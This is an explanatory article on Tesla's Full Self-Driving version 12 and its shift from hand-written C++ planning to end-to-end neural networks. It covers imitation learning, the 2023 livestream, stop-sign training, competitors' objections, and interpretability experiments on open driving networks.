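# Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12 and the move to end-to-end neural networks

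## What version 12 replaced and how it was released

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the driving software that Tesla, the American electric carmaker, offers to owners of its cars. It steers, accelerates and brakes along a route to the driver's chosen destination, on city streets as well as highways. The driver must watch the road the whole time and take over when something goes wrong, which makes FSD a Level 2 system on the engineering body SAE International's scale for automated driving. Since 2024 Tesla has sold it in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

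Before version 12, most of the car's driving decisions followed rules that programmers had written in the programming language C++. In version 12, which reached its first customers in early 2024, the decisions come from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers Tesla set by training it on video of people driving. Tesla has published no technical paper on version 12, so outsiders know about its design from release notes, engineers' talks and remarks by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive.

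### The jobs of driving software

Driving software has to do four things. Perception uses camera images to work out what is around the car, such as where the lanes run, which objects are trucks and which traffic light applies to the car's lane. Prediction estimates where other road users will be in a few seconds. Planning decides where the car goes and how fast. The planner, the part of the software that makes these decisions, usually produces a trajectory. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* defines a trajectory as a sequence of positions, velocities, accelerations, orientations and steering commands. Control then converts the trajectory into movements of the steering, brakes and motor.

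A modular system keeps these jobs in separate parts, joined by interfaces that engineers define. For example, perception might pass the planner a list of objects and lane lines. Engineers can test each part alone, and if the car mishandles a cyclist, they can check whether the cyclist was missing from the list or the planner responded badly. But the planner doesn't receive any information that the interface has no way to represent. Tesla's head of driving software has used smoke as an example. Smoke fills space, so a map of occupied space marks it as an obstacle, even though a car can drive through it.

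An end-to-end network takes in sensor data and outputs a driving action, and engineers train all of it together. It may consist of several joined networks, as long as the correction for a wrong action in training reaches every part, including the layers that process the images. Engineers don't have to decide in advance what information the middle of the network should pass along.

A planner can be a neural network without the whole system being end-to-end. Woven by Toyota's planner was a single network, but it took its input from a separate perception system and a map, and a thin layer of rules on top guaranteed certain behaviour, such as stopping a minimum distance from a red light. So "the planner is now a neural network" is a weaker claim than "the system is now end-to-end". Tesla made both claims at different times in 2023, and evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger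 one.

### Version 11

By 2023 Tesla's perception was already almost entirely learned. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, described it at a computer vision conference that June, when roughly 400,000 cars in the United States and Canada had the software. As Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* explained, video from eight cameras fed several networks. One of them, the occupancy network, divided the space around the car into small cubes and estimated the probability that each was occupied and how whatever occupied it was moving. It did not need to identify the object, which is useful for unusual ones such as a flying trash bin.

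Lanes were harder because they fork and merge, and even people looking at the same road can disagree about how many there are. Tesla used a network that produced the lane map piece by piece, much as a language model produces text word by word. Elluswamy's reason was that the network has to produce a single answer. If the evidence is 60% for one lane and 40% for two, a network that averages will draw a lane and a half, which a planner can't use. Another network output the speed, shape and predicted path of vehicles and pedestrians, so prediction was also largely learned before version 12.

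A set of study notes, *Tesla autopilot planning* (2023), outlines a two-stage design for the old planner. A coarse search first looked for a corridor through which the car could travel, predicting how other road users might move by running the same planner for them. A numerical optimiser then worked out the exact motion inside that corridor. The coarse search came first because an optimiser alone can settle on a mediocre path when every small change to that path makes it worse. For less structured scenes, the notes also list a tree search, in which a network proposed trajectories and the software scored them for safety, comfort, efficiency and likeness to an expert's driving. If the notes are right, the old planner was mostly hand-written but already contained some learned parts.

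Tesla's documents illustrate the hand-written part. The first item in *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* concerns yellow lights. Engineers had recast the decision to stop or go as a trade-off between the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the intersection, and the distance the car would cover across it before the light turned red. Tesla began sending the change to cars on 6 March 2023, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. People at Tesla had chosen those quantities, and colleagues who disagreed could find the code and change it.

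Version 12 removed this layer, but at first only for city streets. According to the release note, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), the update "upgrades the city-streets driving stack to a single end-to-end neural network", replacing more than 300,000 lines of C++. A "stack" here is the set of programs that drive the car. The old stack remained in use on highways.

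The note does not specify what became of the occupancy, lane and object networks. Elluswamy said in his talk that once the networks supply lanes, occupancy and objects, motion planning can be "one more task" for a network instead of a separate system. This suggests that version 12 probably grew out of version 11's perception networks, with a learned planner added and the whole system then trained together. Tesla has not published the details that would confirm or rule this out.

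### Where the learned planner came from

The best account of the planner's origin is in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published in September 2023. The Tesla news site Teslarati reported on a preview of the relevant chapter. In December 2022 Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the team, described the idea to Musk as "like ChatGPT, but for cars." The plan was to train a network on many recordings of human drivers in difficult situations so that it would do what they had done, a method known as imitation learning. By early 2023 the team had put 10 million video clips through what it called the neural network planner.

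Shroff also helped demonstrate the new approach to Musk on a road strewn with trash bins, debris and upturned traffic cones. The car got past them, and the new approach let it break a traffic rule when necessary to avoid an obstacle. This was a good test because a rule-based planner needs an exception, thought of in advance, for every case in which crossing a lane line is sensible. Human drivers make such exceptions all the time, so recordings of them contain plenty. Shroff then told Musk that the car would "never get into a collision" with the new planner switched on, but a demonstration of this kind could not establish that.

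Isaacson told The Economic Club of New York (2023) that Tesla's programmers used to write each rule in code ("red light, stop, green light, go") and that the company was now training its cars on recordings of how people drive. He had spent two years following Musk and sitting in on meetings, and Musk had no control over what he wrote. He is therefore a good source on who proposed what and when, but a much weaker one on how the network works, because there he was repeating what people at Tesla had told him.

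Shroff pitched a learned planner, the weaker of the two claims. Musk described the remaining work in similar terms as late as August 2023. *Tesla Working On “Final Piece Of The FSD AI Puzzle”* (Dnistran, 2023) reported on 3 August on a post in which he called "vehicle control" the last piece of the puzzle. Musk showed the result in public three weeks later.

### The livestream of 25 August 2023

Musk broadcast the drive live on his social network, X. For 45 minutes he sat in the driver's seat of a Model S in Palo Alto, California, filming with a handheld phone while Elluswamy rode along. A forum post, *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12, “Nothing But Nets”*, says the car was Musk's own and had the older of the two computers Tesla was then installing. If so, the network already ran on hardware that customers had.

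Most of the drive went well. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that the car travelled through rush-hour streets around Tesla's engineering headquarters, kept to its lanes and responded to pedestrians and cyclists. At a roundabout, it waited for two approaching cars to pass before continuing. Musk explained the new design there by saying, "There is no line of code that says there is a roundabout." At one stop sign, however, the car slowed and rolled over the painted line without stopping.

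Musk intervened once during the drive, meaning that he took over from the software. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Shows Self-Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic* puts the intervention at 19 minutes and 50 seconds. The car was waiting at a red light in the straight-ahead lane. When the left-turn arrow went green, the car moved off towards the vehicles turning across its path, and Musk braked. "That's why we've not released this to the public yet," he said.

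VICE's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo* quotes Musk as proposing to fix the fault by having Tesla "feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights". He expected that to work. In version 11, an engineer could have looked for the code that matched signals to lanes. With the learned planner, the engineer adds examples, retrains the network, and drives the car again to see whether the fault is gone.

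People drew opposite conclusions from the same few seconds of video. Dan O'Dowd, a software executive who campaigns against FSD, called for an immediate ban. Musk's supporters answered that one error in 40 minutes was pretty good for unreleased software. The video gave little evidence for either view. If interventions come at random, at a steady average rate, then one in 45 minutes is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with anything from about one every eight minutes to one every thirty hours, a range that runs from alarming to rather impressive. The video is even less informative about crashes, since ordinary drivers go years without one.

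Tesla also chose the car, the time and the neighbourhood, which was around its own offices. But the broadcast was live, so nobody could cut the failure or replace it with a second attempt. The drive showed that by August 2023 the software could handle a good stretch of ordinary city traffic, and that it could also misread a common type of intersection. Viewers could see what the car did but not how the software worked, so they had only Musk's word that it had no hand-written rules.

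### From employees to customers

Tesla gave version 12 to its employees first. On 24 November 2023, Musk replied "yes" to a post reporting that employees had begun to receive it, according to Teslarati. Teslarati also wrote that Teslascope, an independent service that tracks Tesla's software, reported on 27 December that version 12.1 was on more than 15,000 employees' cars.

Version 12 reached customers in early 2024, after the end-of-year date Musk had promised. Not a Tesla App, a site that catalogues the company's updates, lists 12.1.2 as the first customer release. Electrek pointed out that the early recipients were long-standing testers, who knew the system best and had a reputation for going easy on Tesla. Electrek had also heard from the internal test fleet that version 12 drove more smoothly and naturally in some situations but had become "dumber" in others.

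A wider release was delayed again. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla releases another “big” FSD Beta V12 update [2023.44.30.25]* attributed the delay to a reported safety incident that required more testing, after which version 12.3 went to a selected group of employees and customers. In spring 2024 Tesla released version 12 to customers generally and changed its label from "Beta" to "Supervised". A slide in Tesla's *2024 annual shareholder meeting keynote* (2024) marks the wide release under the new name.

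Highway driving was the last part Tesla moved to an end-to-end network. The switch came only at the end of September 2024, during the 12.5 releases, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing*. A car on a highway in the summer of 2024 could have version 12 installed and still be driving on the older, hand-written planner, so a crash or a clean record from that period is little evidence about the new one. Figures that combine all the 12.5 releases mix the two designs, an objection Hetzner raised to a comparison that Musk had praised.

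Version 13 was in use by January 2025, version 14 began to reach customers in October 2025, and version 15 went to its first customers on 21 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*. Customers' cars still need a driver, as Schock (2026) stressed in *FSD 15 ist da*. However, Tesla runs a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, which in September 2026 added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, as the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported in *让人类交出方向盘*.

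## How the network learns to drive, by Tesla's account

Tesla's fullest public description of its driving network comes from three conference talks by Ashok Elluswamy. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) set out the design in October 2025. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) covered it again in February 2026, and a June talk of the same name added some details. All three came long after version 12 first reached customers, so parts of them describe versions 13 and 14.

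### From video to steering

Most of the network's input is video from the cameras around the car. The network also receives the navigation route, the car's speed and steering angle, and sound. Sound was probably added later. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), written by University of Sydney roboticists outside Tesla, dates it to version 14. The network outputs the next steering command and the next command to accelerate or brake.

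The network needs some history as well as the current image. At a four-way stop, for example, the car has to remember who arrived first. Elluswamy takes 30 seconds as a reasonable amount and counts the input in tokens, the small pieces into which engineers cut a network's input. 天天值得买 (2026), in *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解*, wrote out the sum from the June slides. It multiplies seven cameras by 36 frames a second, 5 million pixels a frame and 30 seconds, then divides by 25 because each token is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels:

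$$\frac{7 \times 36 \times 5{,}000{,}000 \times 30}{25} \approx 1.5 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Tesla rounds this to two billion. With eight cameras, the number Elluswamy gives elsewhere, the result is 1.7 billion. Sound at 48,000 samples a second and motion readings at 100 a second add only about 1.4 million values, roughly a thousandth as many as the video.

Elluswamy called the sum an illustration and "not the exact configuration". He compared it with leading language models, which take in a million or a couple of million tokens and run in data centres. Tesla's network has to run on a computer in the car, so it presumably compresses or discards most of the video early on, though Tesla hasn't published how. The two billion figure therefore measures the raw data and gives little indication of how much of it the network uses. It probably also overstates version 12's input, since Nebot and Berrio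 Perez date the higher-resolution video and the rate of about 36 frames a second to version 13.

### Copying human drivers

The basic method is imitation learning. Each training example pairs what the car recorded with what the human driver did next. In its standard form, training solves this problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(o),\,a)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the recorded observation, $a$ is the driver's action and $D$ is the collection of recordings. The network has internal numbers $\theta$ and outputs the action $\pi_\theta(o)$ when given $o$. The function $\ell$ measures how far that action is from the driver's. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average gap.

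Tesla has not published its own objective, and the choice of $\ell$ matters. Suppose half of all drivers steer left around a fallen ladder and half steer right. If $\ell$ is the squared difference, the best-scoring answer is the average, which goes straight over the ladder. A network can avoid this by giving a probability to each of many possible actions and then picking one. Elluswamy tends to call the outputs "tokens", but that is only a hint that Tesla may do something similar.

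To shrink the gap, training computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each internal number and how much that change would help. Elluswamy wrote in a post on X, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that the gradients "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". If that is accurate, the system is end-to-end in the strict sense, rather than a learned planner attached to separate perception.

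Imitation works quite well for simple tasks such as keeping to a lane. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways it fails on harder ones.

With so many inputs, plenty of patterns will accompany braking in the recordings without being the reason for it, and a network can learn to respond to those instead of the cause. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking, when it should brake because the vehicle ahead is signalling a turn. The car's own speed can mislead a network in the same way. A car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next, so a network could match human drivers almost perfectly at red lights by learning to stay stopped whenever it is stopped. It would then have trouble when the light turned green.

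Small errors can also carry the car into situations that are missing from the training data. The recordings show what good drivers do in positions that good drivers get into. If they always stay near the middle of the lane, the network never sees how to return from the edge. Suppose the chance of such an error is 0.01% at each step and the network acts 36 times a second. Over ten seconds, or 360 steps, the chance of at least one error is

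$$1 - 0.9999^{360} \approx 3.5\%$$

Over a minute, the chance of at least one error is about 19%. These numbers are invented, and real errors cluster in difficult places instead of occurring at random, but the example shows why recovery matters. If the network recovers at once, ten seconds of driving contain 0.036 bad steps on average. If it stays lost until the ten seconds are over, they contain about 6.4, nearly 180 times as many.

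Tampuu and colleagues list several remedies, all of which add examples of recovery. Engineers can shift the recorded images sideways and pair them with the steering that would bring the car back. They can disturb the steering while a person drives and record how the person corrects it, though this may be too dangerous on a real road. They can also let the network drive and have a person take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla's customers supply this last kind of correction whenever they intervene, and Nebot and Berrio Perez write that version 12 used interventions as a training signal.

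### Choosing what to copy

Elluswamy says the fleet does roughly 500 years of driving every day, or 4.4 million hours. 不举手就发言 (2026), in *Tesla的FSD凭什么领先？*, puts the fleet at 7 million cars. That works out to a little under 40 minutes per car per day, so Elluswamy's figure is plausible. Nearly all of this driving is dull, and Tesla doesn't try to collect it.

Tesla's cars capture selected moments that are likely to be interesting. Some triggers are explicit conditions, and others are small networks that detect particular scenes. Elluswamy mentions school buses and crossing fire engines as worth capturing. Tesla also compares its model's predictions with what happened next, since a large mismatch marks a situation the model hasn't yet learned to predict.

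This selection saves storage, but it also matters for training because the objective above is an average. A network can score well by copying ordinary driving very precisely while handling rare cases badly. Tampuu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on more data made a network worse at new situations for this reason. Musk has nevertheless described progress mainly in terms of volume. Wallstreetcn's *A comprehensive analysis of 10,000 words* (2024) quotes him as saying that a million clips are barely enough and that ten million give results hard to believe. It also reports that he thinks perhaps one part in ten thousand of ordinary driving data is useful, which is closer to Elluswamy's emphasis on selection.

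As evidence that the method works, Elluswamy shows a highway clip in which the car ahead loses control, hits a barrier and bounces back. The Tesla brakes fairly hard, at about 4 metres per second squared, while the other car is still moving out of the Tesla's lane and has not yet hit the barrier. A program that checked only for crossing paths would not have braked at that point. He also said in June that the first software Tesla shipped in China had not been trained on any Chinese data. Both examples are impressive, but Tesla picked them, and the clip can't show how often the network brakes hard for a car that is only changing lanes.

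### Why Tesla gave up separate modules

Elluswamy concedes that modular software was much easier to debug. He says Tesla left it mainly because programmers can't write down what people want from a driver. For example, a car may meet a large puddle on a two-way road. Driving into the oncoming lane is normally a bad idea, and so is driving through deep water. Which is worse depends on the size of the puddle, whether a car is coming, and whether the driver can see far enough to know. He calls this a tiny trolley problem, after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between two harms. The right moment to start braking similarly depends on speed, comfort and the situation.

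This is a good argument for a learned planner, but not yet for training the whole system end-to-end, because a planner with a separate perception system could learn the same trade-off if its inputs included the puddle and the sight line.

Elluswamy's argument about information lost between modules does support the stronger design. Besides details such as smoke, the interface often omits how certain the perception module's detections were. He shows a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and another backing away from geese that are just standing there. The birds' leg movements distinguish the two cases, and a hand-designed interface is unlikely to include them. Tampuu and colleagues had made the same point with a hidden car at night, which a driver can infer from its headlights reflecting off other objects but which would be missing from a list of detected objects.

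Elluswamy also cites predictable delay as an advantage. Conventional code follows different branches in different scenes, so it takes longer in some than in others, while a fixed network does the same amount of calculation each time. This helps at 36 decisions a second, though several networks in a row would have the same advantage. He has also said that the model could "think longer" in difficult cases by reasoning in words before acting, which would make the delay less predictable.

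The last reason is that Tesla expects a general network to keep improving with more data, computing power and size, whereas hand-written fixes tend to break one another, a problem Elluswamy calls whack-a-mole. But retraining can also break things, and he says Tesla needs good evaluation to catch such faults before a release.

### The stop-sign problem

Elluswamy also wrote on X that robots trained on human driving pick up values "aligned with what humans value". Stop signs are an awkward case for this claim because the law requires a full stop and drivers mostly don't make one. According to Kothari's report for InsideEVs on the August 2023 livestream, Elluswamy said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop. A network that copied them would roll through almost every time, and Musk's car did roll over one stop line during the livestreamed drive.

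Tesla had already recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States over this behaviour in early 2022, after talks with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. FSD then had a feature that let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected nobody moving nearby. Because Tesla's engineers had written that feature deliberately, they could disable it with a software update.

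Engineers can't switch off a learned habit that way. They have to change what the network copies, and Kothari reports that Tesla artificially trained the system on stop signs. If Elluswamy's figure is right, each full stop would have to count about 200 times as much as a rolling one for full and rolling stops to have equal weight overall. So people at Tesla still decide how the car should behave at a stop sign, by choosing and weighting the examples. The main difference from the puddle case is that Tesla isn't content with what drivers usually do at stop signs.

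### Rewards, and versions 13 and 14

Reinforcement learning is another way to depart from human habits. The network drives, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward based on what happens. Training then increases the expected total reward instead of the network's resemblance to a human driver. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage recipe in which imitation produces a competent driver and reinforcement learning then improves how it handles rare and dangerous cases. The rewards can cover safety margins, smoothness and fewer interventions.

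Tesla has confirmed only the outline of its reinforcement learning and has not published the rewards it uses. In October 2025 Elluswamy said that Tesla's world simulator, a network that generates video of what would follow a given action, could be used for reinforcement learning by letting the car drive in it for a long time and checking for collisions. In June 2026 he gave the example of a car that parks too close to another because it misjudged the space, and said engineers could correct that "in reinforcement learning or something".

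Somebody has to write the rewards, though, which partly brings back the difficulty that led Tesla to give up hand-written rules. A reward for avoiding collisions is easy to define, but it is hard to define one that weighs discomfort against delay or settles how large a puddle justifies crossing the centre line. Imitation avoids this difficulty because the trade-offs are implicit in the recordings of human driving, but the network also learns the drivers' rolling stops.

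According to 不举手就发言, version 13 could begin a trip from a parked position, reverse out and park at the destination. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 14's model as about 30 times as large as version 12's, with a compressed memory of several seconds of driving. They also mention reports, which they treat as unconfirmed, that it contains several specialised networks and a learned mechanism that chooses among them according to the scene.

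### What the 300,000 lines measure

Musk gave the best-known number about version 12 in the livestream, when he said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that there was "basically none of that in version 12". In the fuller quotation in Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023), those lines are in version 11's control stack, not in the software as a whole. The headline above the quotation nevertheless changed the remark to "not a single line of code".

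The release note that Electrek reproduced repeated "over 300k lines" and limited the change to city streets. Musk put the figure at 330,000 on the January 2024 earnings call, according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. Later articles in Wallstreetcn and 钛媒体 say that "just a few thousand" lines and 2,000 lines remained, respectively. Neither number comes from a Tesla technical document, but they don't contradict Musk, since 2,000 is less than 1% of 300,000 and a speaker might well call that "basically none".

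The number of remaining lines matters less than what they do, since a single line can cap the car's speed or override the network at a red light. The count also leaves out code that any such car needs, such as the programs that read the cameras and run the network, and the code Tesla uses to select clips and train on them. The first cars with version 12 still had the old planner for highways.

The software also did not become simpler, because the decisions moved from C++ into the network's internal numbers, which nobody can read line by line. A shorter program may have fewer ordinary coding bugs, but a network can have a serious fault, like the misread turn arrow on the livestream, even when every line of code is correct. The figure does support the narrower claim that Tesla replaced most of its hand-written city planner.

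### One network or several

Tesla describes the result as a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* questions how meaningful the word "single" is. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis with a three-part system. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera images with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and describes each object in a format learned in training. A model derived from Google's Gemini interprets the scene as a whole, for instance when a police officer is directing traffic around a crash. A third network, the world decoder, uses both results to decide what the car should do. In training, the correction for a wrong decision passes back from the decoder into the other two networks.

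Waymo's system is therefore also end-to-end, judged by where the gradients go. Dragomir Anguelov, a research leader at Waymo, says the term describes how a system is trained, not its structure: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." He thinks that a few large components make development simpler, and that the field has not agreed on whether there should be only one. Tampuu and colleagues use the term even more loosely, for any system in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions, regardless of its inputs or the number of training stages.

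Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and the British company Wayve play down the modules in their systems because investors like the simpler story. Its concrete evidence about Wayve is the company's own diagram, which includes a "safety expert sub-system" even though Wayve presents one foundation model for driving. The suspicion about Tesla rests mostly on motive. Reports of specialised networks inside version 14 are consistent with it, but a network can contain specialised parts and still be trained as a whole.

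Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says a monolithic design makes it "very easy to get started" but falls far short of what full autonomy requires. His reasons include accuracy, speed of response and the difficulty of proving a black box safe. Waymo's engineers can check whether the encoder found every object in a scene before they examine how the decoder responded. Whether Tesla's engineers can do the same depends on what their network produces besides steering and acceleration.

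## Whether the network can be inspected and tested before release

When a modular system fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether perception or the planner was at fault. An end-to-end network may not contain a list of detected objects to check. Its action depends on a huge number of internal values, and the fault may not lie in any one part. Retraining adjusts values throughout the network, so the next version may brake for this pedestrian but mishandle a cyclist that the old version handled well.

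### The objection from Waymo and Mobileye

Two of Tesla's competitors have objected strongly on these grounds. In an interview with Understanding AI, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov called the monolithic design "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a second system in the car, a validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and stops the car from following one that risks a collision. This layer also uses AI, so it brings back some of the black-box problem. But recognizing a bad trajectory is probably easier than producing a good one, and both systems would have to fail at once for the car to follow a bad one. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that even the best AI models hallucinate and that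 a car on the road has no refresh button. That applies to Waymo's networks as much as to Tesla's, and it is a good reason to have the extra layer.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, objected three weeks after Musk's livestream. Chief executive Amnon Shashua and technology chief Shai Shalev-Shwartz wanted engineers to be able to fix any repeatable mistake at once without making the rest of the driving worse. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), they called end-to-end approaches "an engineering nightmare" by that standard. Their evidence was an analogy with the language model GPT-4, which they said had deteriorated as its developers tried to improve it.

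Once customers had version 12, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argued more specifically, in *Autonomous decisions* (2024), that Tesla had moved its hand-written code instead of eliminating it. Code now selects and labels the training examples, for instance by removing rolling stops, and a bug there may be harder to find than a bug in the driving software. This seems right, because a mistake in a rule about stop signs is visible in the rule, while a mistake in the filter shows up only later, in how the car drives.

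In the same essay, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate how long it would take to fix rare failures one by one. They assume the car gets 1,000 situations wrong, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per hour of driving. Together, these cause one failure per million hours. To reach Mobileye's target of one per ten million hours, engineers would have to fix 900 of them. A million cars driving an hour a day would meet about one failure a day, so they conclude that the fixes would take around three years.

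On their own assumptions it takes longer, because failures become rarer as engineers fix them. Each situation comes up about once every 1,000 days, so the time needed to meet 900 of the 1,000 is roughly

$$1000 \times \ln 10 \approx 2300 \text{ days},$$

or more than six years. Tesla's fleet is larger, though. If FSD drove all of the 4.4 million hours a day that Elluswamy's figure implies, the wait would fall to about 17 months, but FSD drives only some of them. The calculation also assumes that each retraining fixes its target and breaks nothing else, which is the very thing in dispute. And as they admit, nobody knows how real failures are distributed.

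Mobileye has since softened its position. In 2023 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called the end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient". Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) described the company's product as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's technical essay *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (May 2026) stated that their analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work", but argued that collecting more data is a slow way to improve. If error falls with the tenth root of the amount of data, as they say it roughly does for large language models, then cutting it a hundredfold takes $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ times as much data. Mobileye still demands redundancy, and Gasgoo's *C Talk* describes end-to-end learning as one of several parallel subsystems.

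### Tesla's readable outputs

Elluswamy replies that engineers can attach "all kinds of probes" to an end-to-end network. Besides the driving action, the network can learn to produce auxiliary outputs that people can read. According to 天天值得买, his June 2026 slides list occupied space and its motion, vehicles and pedestrians, traffic signals, road edges, lanes, speed limits, likely interactions between road users, and plain-language reasons for a decision. For the 3D scene, Tesla uses a version of Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small translucent blobs. Elluswamy says the usual method can take half an hour, while Tesla's takes hundreds of milliseconds and runs inside the same network that produces the steering.

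In one of his examples, a road is closed and a sign marks a detour. The network answers a series of questions to work out that the car can't follow its route straight ahead because barriers block it, and that it should turn left because the sign points left. Writing all this out before each action would take too long while driving, so Tesla can use such reasoning in training and then detach it, or keep it for debugging.

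Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz guessed in 2024 that Tesla's network had a branch of this kind, partly because the car's screen displayed the surrounding traffic and partly because Tesla had bought, by their estimate, 2,000 lidars, which could supply correct distances for training. They also thought such a branch would help the network learn. A tractor appears somewhere in the picture far more often than directly in front of the car, so a network that has to mark every vehicle learns about tractors from many more examples than one that only has to copy the driver.

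These outputs answer part of the objection. If the 3D scene lacks a pedestrian whom the car nearly hit, Tesla's engineers have a good lead. But a readable output need not be what caused the action. In the simplest design with two branches, the network turns its input $x$ into an internal state $h$, and each branch works from that state:

$$h = f(x), \qquad a = g(h), \qquad r = q(h)$$

Here $a$ is the driving action and $r$ is the readable output, and $a$ does not depend on $r$. The readable branch can draw a pedestrian correctly while the driving branch does not use that information, or it can leave out a pedestrian for whom the car does brake. In a strictly modular system, by contrast, $a = g(r)$. The planner receives only the list of detected objects, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list, that explains why the car did not respond to them.

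If Tesla generates a written explanation after the network has made a decision, the explanation can be sensible and still misdescribe how the network made it. Written explanations avoid this problem only if the network generates them first and then acts on them.

Waymo has this problem too. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that Waymo's components exchange learned codes as well as readable objects, so the objects may not be what determined the trajectory. But Waymo also uses the objects to check the trajectory while the car is driving. This check doesn't depend on why the network chose the path, because the car must not take a path that runs through a detected pedestrian, whatever the reason. Elluswamy presents Tesla's outputs mainly as aids to training and debugging, and those uses would not stop a bad action on the road.

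### Reality View

Version 15 gave drivers a much more detailed picture of the car's surroundings. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Reality View recreates the street in real time, lets the driver move a virtual camera around the car, and marks where FSD intends to turn or park. Earlier displays showed plain grey models. According to 钛媒体, the new one includes the buildings along the street and the lights strung in roadside trees.

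Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, reports that an AI model with a billion parameters generates the picture on the car's screen as video, so it should not be taken for the network's own view of the road. Such a model fills in whatever looks plausible. A cyclist on the screen doesn't establish that the planner took the cyclist into account, and a missing cyclist may be only a drawing error. If the model is separate from the driving network, the picture is even weaker evidence of what the planner used. The marker for the intended turn is more useful, since it presumably comes from the planner and the driver can compare it with what the car then does.

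DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, criticized Tesla for giving drivers something to watch other than the road. The driver is the main safeguard in a Level 2 car. People may also trust a photographic picture more than they trusted the grey shapes, even if it is no better as evidence.

### Experiments on open networks

To find out what causes an action, researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the action changes. Outsiders can't do this inside Tesla's network, but two research groups did it in 2026 with networks whose internal values they could read.

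Both used a sparse autoencoder. The values inside a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites them as a combination of a few "features" from a larger dictionary:

$$x \approx Dz, \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } m \text{ entries of } z \text{ different from zero}$$

Here $x$ holds the original values, $D$ is the dictionary, and $z$ gives the strength of each feature. Researchers try to name a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most. They can then turn it up or down and rerun the rest of the driving network.

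*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studied two driving networks, GTRS and iPad, on NAVSIM, a public collection of driving scenes. GTRS scores each possible trajectory separately on criteria such as progress, collisions and traffic lights. Using a dictionary of 256 features, the study found several that became active when there was a car ahead, one of which also affected the traffic-light score. A car close in front often means an intersection, so the network had learned to treat it as evidence about the light. In iPad, removing the rear camera made no difference to the features, which suggests that the network had never learned to use that camera.

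They then switched off three features in GTRS, chosen because one lowered several scores and the other two were closely related to it. The driving improved on most measures:

| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions it would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
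| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the dictionary had itself lowered performance somewhat, so the fairer comparison is with the original network's 0.524. Changing the three features still improved on that without retraining, but much of the gain may come from general caution, since the car also made less progress. The gain didn't come from repairing the shortcut that Motzkus and Bernhard found, which links the car ahead to traffic lights. The feature they single out for that link wasn't among the three, and the traffic-light score hardly changed.

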